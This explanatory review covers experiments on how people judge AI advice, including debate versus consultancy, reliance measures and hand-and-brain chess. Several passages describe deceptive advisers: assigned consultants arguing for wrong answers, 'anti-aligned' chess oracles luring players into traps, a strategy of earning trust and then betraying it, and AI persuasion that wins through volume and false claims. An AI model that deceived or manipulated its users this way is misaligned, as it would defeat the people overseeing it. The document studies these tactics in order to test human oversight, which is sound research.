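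Which method is more accurate overall then depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose judges using open consultancy are right 95% of the time when the adviser has chosen correctly and 10% when it hasn't, and that the figures for debate are 90% and 45%. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, overall accuracy is 91% with open consultancy and 88% with debate. If it is right 75% of the time, overall accuracy is 74% with open consultancy and 79% with debate. The two methods are equally accurate when the adviser is right 87.5% of the time. As models improve, open consultancy becomes harder to beat on average accuracy, even if debate remains much better at catching the remaining errors.

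### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people have opinions to defend, unlike a short story they know nothing about. The 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while assigned consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

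Accuracy stayed the same because the consultant swayed judges about equally whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. When it argued for the right answer, the share of judges who held that answer rose from 62% to 84%, based on the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report. When it argued for the wrong answer, the share who held the wrong answer rose from 39% to 63%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and a larger group of people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They used ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, and had about half of the judges start with a false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and the debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with assigned consultancy.

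The rise is statistically significant, but it starts from below chance. Judges who dropped their initial beliefs and guessed at random would also have improved, from 41% to 50%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 people, and a group that size would score 57.6% or higher about one time in eleven if everyone guessed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate can weaken false beliefs than that it led these judges to the correct answers. Accuracy reached a more impressive 65.3% when groups of judges voted, with more weight given to confident judges.

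The table shows how human judges did in each experiment.

| | Adviser | Without or before help | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

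Debate does better than consultancy in four of the five rows, but every consultancy figure is for assigned consultancy. No experiment with human judges appears to have compared debate with open consultancy since *Confirmation bias* recommended that baseline in 2025. It is therefore still unknown whether debate helps people more than an adviser that says what it believes.

### Judges who expect lies

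Judges in assigned consultancy usually know that the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so they have no reason to trust it. This makes the score easy to interpret, but it removes the temptation to trust the adviser, which causes blind deference in other settings.

Suppose a judge notices something odd in an answer, and such oddities are twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones. If the adviser is right half the time, as in the experiment, the oddity lowers the odds that the answer is right from 1:1 to 1:2, or 33%, and she rejects it. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the same oddity lowers the odds from 19:1 to 9.5:1, or 90%, and she should accept it. So if the answer is wrong, she catches the error only in the experiment, even though she examines the answer equally well in both cases.

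High accuracy in assigned consultancy is therefore weak evidence of whether people would act on their doubts after months with an adviser that is nearly always right.

Telling participants less is a partial solution. The people in Liu's quiz weren't told how often the advice was wrong, and they often followed wrong advice. But Claude became less persuasive over the ten questions, while the human persuaders didn't, so participants seem to have grown wary of it fairly quickly.

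Assigned consultancy is still the most direct way to measure how often checks on an AI's claims fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers mathematical guarantees for people who check an AI's claims through several rounds of questions, provided there are limits on how often a single check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. These limits have to be estimated for each application. An adviser that defends false claims as hard as it can is a good way to do this, because checks that catch only careless mistakes will fail against it.

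### Chess oracles

Chess is well suited to testing deceptive advice because engines can supply both excellent moves and bad moves that are hard to spot. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two kinds of adviser, called oracles. A friendly oracle wants the player to win, and an "anti-aligned" one wants the player to lose. Both are far stronger at chess than the player, who is given one at random and knows the odds but not which one it is. The odds are bad enough that the player would do better to always ignore the oracle than to always obey it.

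To create the oracles, they would use the method behind AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. They would train four AIs: the player, the two oracles and an opponent with no information about the oracles. Before each move, the oracle would send the player a message, which might be a single move, several moves or a move with reasons. People could take the player's place once the oracles were good enough.

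An anti-aligned oracle has to steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good to a human, because the player would stop listening if it just recommended terrible moves. The friendly oracle may also struggle to persuade the player when the best move looks strange, because anything it says to win their trust could also come from a liar. It might have to recommend a slightly worse move that the player can understand.

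Miller and colleagues also explain when it makes sense to blindly follow an adviser that is probably lying. If a prize is behind one of ten doors, and an oracle that knows which one has a 20% chance of being friendly, a player who follows the oracle wins 20% of the time, against 10% for a random guess, even though she can't assess the advice. The same can happen in chess when the player is already losing badly, since bad advice can hardly make things worse. An experimenter would learn little from those moves. The researchers suggest recording the player's estimate of her winning chances throughout the game, or using a game such as Go with the final score as the payoff, so that even a losing player can do worse by following bad advice.

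Another of their examples shows when good advice is evidence of honesty. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors and gets a suggestion from an oracle before each. If the first suggestion leads to the great prize, she can trust the second, because an oracle that wanted to harm her would never have given the great prize away. But if there is also a trap that works only on the second door she opens and does more harm than the great prize does good, a hostile oracle would give her the great prize to lead her into the trap. The first suggestion is then no longer evidence that the oracle is honest.

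A long record of good answers is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest adviser would have lost more by giving them than it could gain by lying later. In an experiment with a fixed payment per question, a hostile adviser gains little by being helpful first. Adding a single high-stakes question at the end would make it worthwhile to build trust and then lie, and would test whether people fall for this.

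### Deception Chess

In 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a version that people could play without training any oracles. A weak player gets advice from three stronger ones, two of whom are lying, and the experimenter checks whether the weak player improves. The aim was to learn whether people could get AI systems they couldn't trust to do alignment research. Zane, a member of the forum LessWrong, organised the games and called them *Deception Chess*.

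In the first game, Alex played a computer opponent of about 1200 to 1300. Zane estimated Alex's strength at 800 to 900 on the US rating scale. By the usual formula, a player 400 points weaker than their opponent can expect to score about 9%. The advisers, at 1500 to 1600, were stronger than both, and Zane was the honest one. The four discussed the moves in a chat for two and a half hours, and Alex won.

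Alex won without working out whom to trust. Afterwards he gave a 70% chance that the honest adviser was Aphyer, who was one of the liars. Aphyer had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could. At one point, all the advisers thought that moving the queen to the centre was best, but Aphyer talked Alex out of it with an invented story about the queen getting trapped. A chess engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, and that Aphyer's advice had probably saved the game.

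Alex had decided to judge the moves rather than the people. He found it much easier to evaluate a suggested move than to find a good one himself. He also avoided risky moves, so he turned down a strong pawn move from Zane near the end. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should keep quiet about good moves that look suspicious.

The second game went badly. Max, who was new to chess, had advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com, a more generous scale, and played a slightly weaker computer. The larger skill gap made it harder for the honest adviser to explain himself. Max couldn't follow more than a move or two ahead, and the discussion turned to general principles, which the liars could invoke just as easily. On move 22, one of the liars urged him to take a rook with his knight. The honest adviser said this was a terrible mistake. Max was short of time and took the rook. The computer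 then took his queen, and he lost twelve moves later. He said afterwards that he had been sure this adviser was lying, but he hadn't realised there were two liars.

Max had also misunderstood chess notation. On one move the advisers told him to advance a pawn on the edge of the board, and he moved the pawn next to it. Zane listed this and the time limit as problems with the experiment. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who supervise AI systems will also be confused and short of time, and that a good adviser would notice this and deal with it. Another replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers.

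Both have a point, and a comparison group would settle most of the disagreement. If similar beginners with three honest advisers also confuse the notation and lose, the lying wasn't to blame. If honest advisers explain the notation and the beginners then win, the confusion is part of what the liars could exploit. In Max's game, the honest adviser did explain some of the notation during the opening.

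Zane never organised a third game. One win in two games is compatible with any true winning rate from about 1% to 99%. To detect a fall from 50% wins with honest advisers to 30% with two liars, an experimenter would need about 90 games of each kind. Each game occupies a player and three advisers for a little over two hours, so the 180 games would take roughly 1,600 hours of people's time.

Wins are also a poor measure, since Alex won partly on a liar's advice. It would be more efficient and informative to show players separate positions, let the advisers argue about each one, and have an engine grade the chosen move. A two-hour session could produce perhaps twenty graded decisions instead of one result. The drawback is that advisers couldn't build trust over a game and betray it later, unless each player kept the same advisers across positions.

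### When the adviser out-argues everyone

The liars in these games were amateurs, and GPT-4 was bad at lying in 2023. Newer models are much better at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Each persuader argued for a UK policy in a text chat, and people rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about another topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

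Most of the AI advantage seems to have come from the amount of text the models produced. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. People were more convinced when they were given more factual claims, and whether the claims were true made little difference. When more of the claims were false, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

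This is a problem for anyone relying on people to notice lies unaided. Assigned consultancy can still be useful, because if an adviser could convince people of anything, judges would score 50%, and the experimenter would correctly conclude that the judges added nothing. But judges who reach 80% against one adviser may do much worse against a more persuasive one, so the experimenter has to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

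The adviser also has to argue for the wrong answer as well as it can. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a model may defend a wrong answer weakly, which will make its judges look more skilled than they are. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters would drift towards the same position, so they instructed each one to argue consistently for its own.

The findings apply less directly to debate, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policy rather than right answers, and nobody contradicted the persuader. Their results suggest that if debate works, it works because the opponent exposes false claims, since listeners rarely do so themselves. To expose them, the opponent needs evidence the judge can check, such as the certified quotations in the short-story experiments. Without those quotations, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a dishonest debater could invent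 a different story.

Limiting how much an adviser can write may also make it less persuasive than the chatbots people use. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters 150 words per argument, and Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words per turn. Limits are useful because judges get tired and longer arguments may win on length alone. But a short limit removes much of what let AI systems beat world champions. To learn how people would cope with a deceptive chatbot in ordinary use, experimenters should also test a group whose adviser has no word limit.

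## Measuring whether people tell right advice from wrong

Whatever adviser an experimenter uses, she records what it recommended and what each person answered. How much she can learn from this depends largely on whether she also recorded each person's answer before they saw the advice.

### First answer, advice, final answer

In most recent experiments, participants answer a question alone, then see the machine's answer, then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Twenty used this sequence, and four showed the advice with the question (some did both).

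If the advice appears together with the question, agreement is hard to interpret. When a participant and the AI both label a hotel review fake, the participant may have copied the AI or may have thought so anyway. The experimenter can still compare how often people follow right and wrong advice, but can't tell who changed their mind. Testing a separate group without AI shows what people know on average, but not what a particular participant knew about a particular question.

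The drawback of asking people for an answer before they see the advice is that it may change how they respond to the advice. Someone who has already answered may think harder about the advice, or may cling to her answer out of pride. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that compared asking for an answer first with showing the advice at once. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and their accuracy was about the same either way. That is only one task, so an experimenter interested in ordinary chatbot use should show the advice at once to a random subset of participants and check whether they follow it more than those who answer first.

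### Two people with the same score

Ana and Ben each answer 200 two-choice questions with help from a machine that is right on 150 of them. Ana always copies its answer and gets 150 right. Ben follows 130 of the machine's 150 right answers and rejects 20 of its 50 wrong ones, so he also gets 150 right.

Ana and Ben differ in discrimination, which is the rate at which a person follows right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Ana follows all the advice, so hers is 1 − 1 = 0. Ben follows right advice 130 times out of 150 and wrong advice 30 times out of 50, so his is 130/150 − 30/50, or about 0.27. If they kept the same habits with a worse or a better machine, their scores would no longer be equal.

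| Machine's accuracy | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 95% | 95% | 84% |

Ben's scrutiny does not show in the score at all when the machine is 75% accurate, and it lowers the score when the machine is 95% accurate. At 95%, the machine gives only 10 wrong answers in 200. Ben catches 4 of them, but he also rejects about 25 of the 190 right ones. If he still caught 4 wrong answers, he would have to reject no more than about 2% of the right ones to gain from checking.

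The projection is a little unfair to Ben, because he might reject fewer answers once he noticed how good the machine was. But a better machine's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### What the common measures show

Suppose Ana and Ben had each answered alone first and got 120 questions right: 90 of the 150 that the machine got right and 30 of the 50 that it got wrong. Each of them then disagreed with the machine on 90 questions. The machine was right on 60 of these, and the person was right on the other 30. Ana switched to the machine's answer all 90 times. Ben switched on 40 of the 60 where the machine was right and on 10 of the 30 where he was right. When the machine agreed with him, he kept his answer.

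The table applies the usual measures to these answers. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give formulas for most of them.

| Measure | Formula | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | final answers matching the machine's ÷ all answers | 100% | 80% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the machine's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 100% | 56% |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 67% | 67% |
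| Overreliance | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 100% | 60% |
| Underreliance | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 0% | 13% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 100% | 67% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 0% | 67% |

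For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

If a nurse expects a patient to stay four days, the machine says eight, and she settles on seven, the weight is 3/4. Copying gives 1 and ignoring the advice gives 0. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down.)

A copier like Ana does very well on several of these measures but fails on overreliance and RSR. She has no underreliance and a perfect RAIR, and she matches Ben on accuracy after disagreement. Her agreement rate, switch fraction and weight of advice are at their maximum, but those three only measure how much people follow a machine, not whether they should.

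Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR as a pair in 2023. A high score on either one alone is easy to get, since someone who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100%. On two-choice questions, RAIR + RSR − 1 is a person's discrimination on the questions where she and the machine disagreed. It is 0 for Ana and 0.33 for Ben. It is also 0 for someone who never switches, and it averages 0 for someone who switches at random.

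The pair of measures counts only questions where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both, as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out case by case. It leaves out the other questions because agreement can be a coincidence. On 20 of the questions that the machine got wrong, Ben had already given the same wrong answer. The ordinary measure of overreliance counts these against him, although the machine didn't change his mind. But leaving them out also has a drawback, because a person who might have found her own mistake may stop looking when a machine agrees with her.

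Overreliance rates also depend on what a study divides by, so readers have to check. Ben followed wrong advice on 30 of 50 questions, which gives 60% overreliance. In 30 cases his first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and he switched to the wrong answer in 10 of them, or 33%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides those 10 cases by all 90 disagreements between Ben's first answer and the advice, which gives 11%.

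Studies of explanations show why researchers should report both RAIR and RSR. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case, meaning people corrected more of their own mistakes. But they also lowered RSR compared with no explanation, meaning people gave up more right answers.

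The share of advice people handle correctly, by following right advice and overriding wrong advice, can hide blind deference. When a machine is mostly right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise this share. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

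### Few cases and mixed groups

RSR uses only questions that the person first got right and the AI then gave wrong advice on, and a short experiment may contain hardly any. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 249 people answered logic questions in batches of six, and the AI was wrong on two questions in each batch, so one person's RSR for a batch is based on at most two questions. The values varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 0.43 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1.

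The experiment's main finding is that people who overestimated how many questions they had got right relied too little on the AI. Their RAIR on the first batch was 0.27, compared with 0.58 for people who judged their scores accurately. However, He and colleagues identified the overestimators by comparing their guesses with their actual final scores on the same six questions. People who reject good advice score lower, which makes them more likely to count as overestimators. The method therefore creates part of the link between overestimation and low reliance. A fairer test would measure overestimation on one batch and reliance on another.

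Across both batches, participants switched in 45.3% of disagreements, and He and colleagues conclude that they didn't blindly rely on the AI. That is true on average, but an average can't show whether some participants always copied the AI. If 45 out of 100 people always switched and 55 never did, the average would also be 45%, even though nobody was responding to the quality of the advice. It therefore helps to report how many people switched every time.

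All of these measures also treat an answer as simply right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's answer can be partly correct or concern a matter of opinion. One solution is to divide the answer into claims that experts can grade separately, and record which of them the participant accepts.

### How much discrimination comes from prior knowledge

Positive discrimination doesn't prove that someone examined the advice. Like a judge in assigned consultancy, she may only be using what she already knew. If the AI's errors are unrelated to what she knows, and she answers two-choice questions correctly with probability *h* when working alone, her own knowledge gives her a discrimination of up to 2*h* − 1. Deferring when she is unsure can't raise that limit. A higher figure suggests that she learned something from the advice itself.

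Ben got 60% right alone, so he needs a score above 0.20 to show that his checking adds anything to his knowledge. He scored 0.27, but with only 50 wrong answers, the standard error is about 0.07. An experimenter would need more questions, or more people like Ben, to be confident that his checking helps. If he could get 63% right alone, his knowledge would be enough to explain his score.

### Trusting too much or trusting at the wrong time

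A person can follow an AI's advice too often, or follow it about as often as she should but on the wrong questions. Telling her how accurate the AI is might fix the first problem, but she can only fix the second by getting better at judging particular answers.

Guo and colleagues separate the two losses. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she goes with the machine,

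γ = P(final answer = machine's answer | machine's answer ≠ first answer),

and compare her score, *B*, with three others:

- *R*₀ is the better of the person's score alone and the machine's.
- *R* is the score of an ideal chooser who makes the best use of the available information to pick between the person's first answer and the machine's.
- *R*ₘ is the best score the ideal chooser could get if she had to follow the machine as often as the real person does.

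The loss from the wrong reliance level is then (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀). The loss from relying on the AI in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss, is (*R*ₘ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀).

In Ben's case, *R*₀ is the machine's score of 150. An ideal chooser who always knew who was right would also get all 90 disagreements right and score 180. Ben followed the machine in 50 disagreements. The machine was right in 60, so someone who chose the best 50 to follow would lose only 10 points, which makes *R*ₘ 170. Ben scored 150, which is 30 points below the ideal. He lost 10 of those points by following the machine too rarely and 20 by following it on the wrong questions.

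This definition can reverse the ordinary diagnosis, under which Ben seems mainly to overrely because he accepted 30 wrong answers and rejected only 20 right ones. He followed the machine in 56% of the disagreements, while the ideal chooser would have followed it in 67%, so by this definition he underrelies. The results differ because he had already made 20 of those 30 mistakes himself, so those cases weren't disagreements.

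Because Ana always follows the machine, she never chooses which advice to accept, so her *R*ₘ is 150, the same as her score. Her discrimination loss is therefore zero, and all her loss comes from her reliance level. A low discrimination loss doesn't show that a person can tell right advice from wrong, so a researcher looking for blind deference has to read it together with γ.

The ideal chooser in this example also has perfect foresight, which no real person has. Guo and colleagues call its performance an upper bound. They calculate a tighter upper bound by grouping similar cases and telling the chooser only how often each side is right within each group.

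Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations had helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so Bansal's team suspected overreliance. Guo's team confirmed that people followed the AI more than they should have, but found that this barely hurt their performance. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped very little.

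In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than they were that even the ideal chooser scored only slightly higher than the AI alone, so no group of participants could have shown much complementarity. An experimenter can check for this in advance by collecting first answers in a pilot and calculating the ideal chooser's score.

### A quiz team with two AIs

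In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded all the data needed for these measures in a much livelier setting, two quiz tournaments. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams. Before each round or game, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, the players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw both AIs' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

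| | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AI answers every time | 77.6% |
| Players or at least one AI correct | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The team did better than a perfect choice between the two AIs would have. But only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, so the players may have mostly been deciding which AI to copy.

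The figures allow a rough test of this. If a randomly chosen AI is right 59.4% of the time and at least one is right 77.6% of the time, then both were right on 41.2% of the questions, exactly one on 36.4%, and neither on 22.4%. A hypothetical team could keep its first answer whenever that answer is right, copy the AIs when they agree, and otherwise flip a coin between them. The players were right on about half of the questions that at least one AI got right. If that share was the same whether one or both AIs were right, this hypothetical team would score about 72%, with 43 points from its own answers, 20 from questions where both AIs were right, and 9 from coin flips.

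The real teams scored over nine points more than the coin-flippers, so they seem to have been good at choosing between AIs. The estimate of the coin-flippers' score is rough because it depends on how the players' knowledge overlapped with the AIs', but Gor and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can calculate it exactly. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the coin-flippers always know when their first answer is right. The paper's text also puts the players' accuracy alone at only slightly more than a third, and using that lower figure would reduce the coin-flippers' score further.

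One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams chose their answers. When teams changed an answer without simply following two AIs that agreed, they relied on their own knowledge of the subject about 75% of the time and were right in 91% of those cases. They relied on the AIs' explanations about 10% of the time and were right in 83% of those cases. When they relied on the confidence scores, they were right only 55% of the time. These percentages leave out questions that nobody got right, which raises the accuracy figures, but they fit the familiar experience of being unable to recall a name, such as a composer's, and then recognising it when an AI suggests it.

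This is scrutiny, since the same knowledge lets a player reject a wrong name. But it is easier than checking a single AI, because when two answers differ, the team knows at least one is wrong. Someone with only one adviser has to suspect an error without that clue.

Teams did less well when both AIs were wrong. This happened on 22.4% of the questions, and at most 7.7% of final answers differed from both AIs' answers, so teams gave one of the wrong AI answers in at least 65% of these cases. That doesn't show carelessness, because they usually had no better answer and there was no penalty for a wrong bonus answer. But the high score is weak evidence of how teams would handle an error shared by all their advisers.

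The team's four-point lead over a perfect choice between AIs seems to come mostly from knowledge the players already had. They were right while both AIs were wrong on 3.6% of the questions, and they usually kept their answers when they were right. The final score is half a point above 81.2%, which suggests that they also worked out a few new answers after reading the AIs' suggestions. Guo's ideal chooser can't do this because she has to pick one of the existing answers. But the difference is small enough to be a grading error, particularly as software graded the AIs' answers.

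The study also shows that an AI's agreement can keep people from correcting a wrong answer. In 31 cases, one AI repeated the players' wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and the players failed to switch in 20. With a single AI that agreed with them, they would have had even less reason to reconsider, and neither RAIR nor RSR would have included the case.

### What questionnaires can add

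Most experimenters also ask participants how they felt about working with the machine. They did so in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, usually asking about confidence or trust.

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two questionnaires specifically about cooperation and tested them in three studies with 409 people. The tasks included a cooperative card game and work with a language model. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how good a partner people found the AI during one task. It is based on eight qualities of a good teammate, such as making one's intentions clear, knowing one's limits and accepting direction. The Teaming Perception Scale covers the sense of being a team and the investment and support of both the person and the AI.

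Both scales distinguished better partners from worse ones, but as Attig and colleagues say, they measure how people experience cooperation, not how well it turns out. Ana could honestly give her machine top marks for reliability and support. If it became hostile but stayed polite and confident, she might not change her ratings.

The questions about the person's own contribution are more useful for detecting blind deference when an experimenter compares the answers with behaviour. A person who copies the machine's advice and reports that she contributed little understands her role, but if she feels that she contributed a great deal, she is mistaken about it and may be less likely to notice that nobody is checking the machine.

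Questionnaires can also suggest why people check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.43), so the reports explain only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Checking can also come before distrust, since someone who finds mistakes will trust the AI less afterwards. Asking about trust before and after the task would help to separate the two. The later questions should come before participants learn their scores, or people may rate the cooperation by whether they won.

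## Making the person act without the machine's answer

A person can copy a machine only if it gives her a complete answer. An experimenter can design the task so that she never gets one, or let her work with the machine and then test her without it.

### Sharing one side of a chessboard

In hand-and-brain chess, two partners play the same side. On each turn, the "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a legal move with a piece of that type. In alternating chess, the partners take turns making whole moves and can't consult each other. In either game, the novice who beat a master by copying an engine would have to make some decisions of his own.

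Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, used both games to study what makes a strong engine a good partner for a weak player. In their alternating game, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it. Every team had the same weak player, a version of the engine Maia that imitates people rated about 1100 on the website Lichess, who are better than only about a fifth of its players. One team paired Maia with Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero that plays better than any human. The other team paired Maia with one of three engines designed to play alongside it.

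The "tree" engine looks ahead using Maia's predictions of what each side will play. The "attuned" engine is Leela after further training on games between mixed teams. The "expector" has a copy of Maia and picks the move with the best average result across the two partners who might play next. Suppose a brilliant move gives the team a 90% chance of winning if the strong partner plays next, but only 50% if Maia does. A simpler move gives 80% and 76%. The coin flip makes both partners equally likely, so the brilliant move averages 70% and the simpler one 78%, and the expector plays the simpler one.

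The table shows each team's share of the points against Leela's team, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column shows how the strong engine did alone against Leela in ordinary chess.

| Maia's partner | Alternating chess | Hand-and-brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–57% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55–56% | 5–13% |
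| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three engines were better partners for Maia than Leela was, although Leela easily beat them in ordinary chess. A second Maia did far worse in the same role, so the engines' advantage wasn't simply that they were weaker and therefore more like Maia.

In alternating chess, each move by the expector lowered its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But the expector's Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. Over one move by each partner, the expector's team lost 0.63 points less than Leela's.

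Part of this result came from the expector setting traps for the opposing team, which also had a Maia, rather than from cooperation. The expector scored 57% when Hamade and colleagues changed it to only help its partner, and 62.5% when they changed it to only trick the opposing Maia.

The weak partners in these experiments were also engines, not people. The expector had an accurate model of Maia, and its score fell to 44% when a weakened version of the engine Stockfish replaced Maia on both teams. With 23 engines that each imitated a particular Lichess player, its median score was 53.3%. That result is encouraging, but unlike people, these engines don't get tired or lose trust in their partner. Hamade and colleagues name experiments with human players as the next step.

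The rules of hand-and-brain prevent the hand from copying a move, but they also prevent it from refusing a bad piece, which is a drawback for studying deference. If the brain names the queen when every queen move loses, the hand still has to play one. An experimenter could let the hand refuse the named piece a few times per game and have the machine name a losing piece at moves chosen in advance. She could then use the refusals to calculate the person's discrimination between good and bad suggestions.

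She should also check how much the person gets to decide. An engine built to limit a weak partner's mistakes might often name a piece with only one legal move, and then the person would in effect be copying again. She could measure the person's contribution by replaying the same positions with a program that picks randomly among the named piece's legal moves, then comparing the results. Hamade and colleagues ran a similar check on the strong partner. Maia without a partner scored 40% against Leela's team, so having Leela name the pieces added only about ten points.

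### People as hand and brain

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 members of a chess club play hand-and-brain with a version of Maia rated 1500. At the start of every turn, the player chose whether to be the hand or the brain. The players' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, and each played a full game against a computer opponent close to their level. They knew their partner was an AI but not how strong it was.

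The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, scoring 71% of the points. A player alone would expect about 50% against an equal opponent. But nobody played alone for comparison, and the AI was much stronger than some of the players and weaker than others, so the score doesn't show whether the teams achieved complementarity.

In *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, Kevin Yang, a chess master who worked on the study, describes an earlier stage with eight players. He expects that people partnered with a top engine would make it the brain almost every time. The researchers chose Maia partly because it makes humanlike mistakes, which they say meant participants couldn't blindly trust it. That is true for the stronger players, but a partner rated 1500 would judge almost any position better than someone rated 400, so it would have been sensible for such a player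 to hand over as much as the rules allow.

Players switched roles on about a third of their moves. The team's next move after a switch was worse, losing the equivalent of 0.79 pawns on average, compared with 0.60 when the player kept the same role. Switching may have distracted them, or they may have switched when they didn't know what to do. Yang reported that the first eight players switched more in complex positions, but Nargund and colleagues found no significant link in the full sample between switching and how critical the position was beforehand.

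The interviews give more detail about how players scrutinized the AI. One player made the AI the brain when a piece was hanging (open to capture) "to see if it knows to move [a hanging piece] away". Another lost a knight because of an early AI move and from then on tried to leave the AI as few options as possible. A third had no time to think through the AI's moves and kept relying on it because it might see further ahead. Two players came to believe that the AI was playing badly on purpose, although Maia was only imitating human mistakes.

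An experimenter could measure such reactions by making the AI blunder at set points and recording whether players then give it less to decide. Their choice of role shows this only roughly, because either role leaves half of the decision to the AI. Many players felt that the brain had more control, but others may not, so the experimenter would need to ask each player which role they think has more.

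### Information that only the person has

Copying also fails when the machine lacks a fact it needs, as in assistance games, where only the human knows the goal. Having the person carry out the moves isn't enough.

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a maze game in which a person and a language model each control a figure, and the team succeeds when either figure reaches the exit. On each turn, the model can move its own figure, recommend a direction to the person, or hand over the turn without advice. The model sees the whole maze, while the person sees only the area around their own figure. The person therefore knows nothing about the maze that the model doesn't, but their figure sometimes starts two steps closer to the exit than the model's.

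OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always moved its own figure first when that figure was closer or the distances were equal. When the person was closer, it let them move first 82.5% of the time. These results support Li and colleagues' argument that a model that rarely involves its human partner may be dividing the work correctly.

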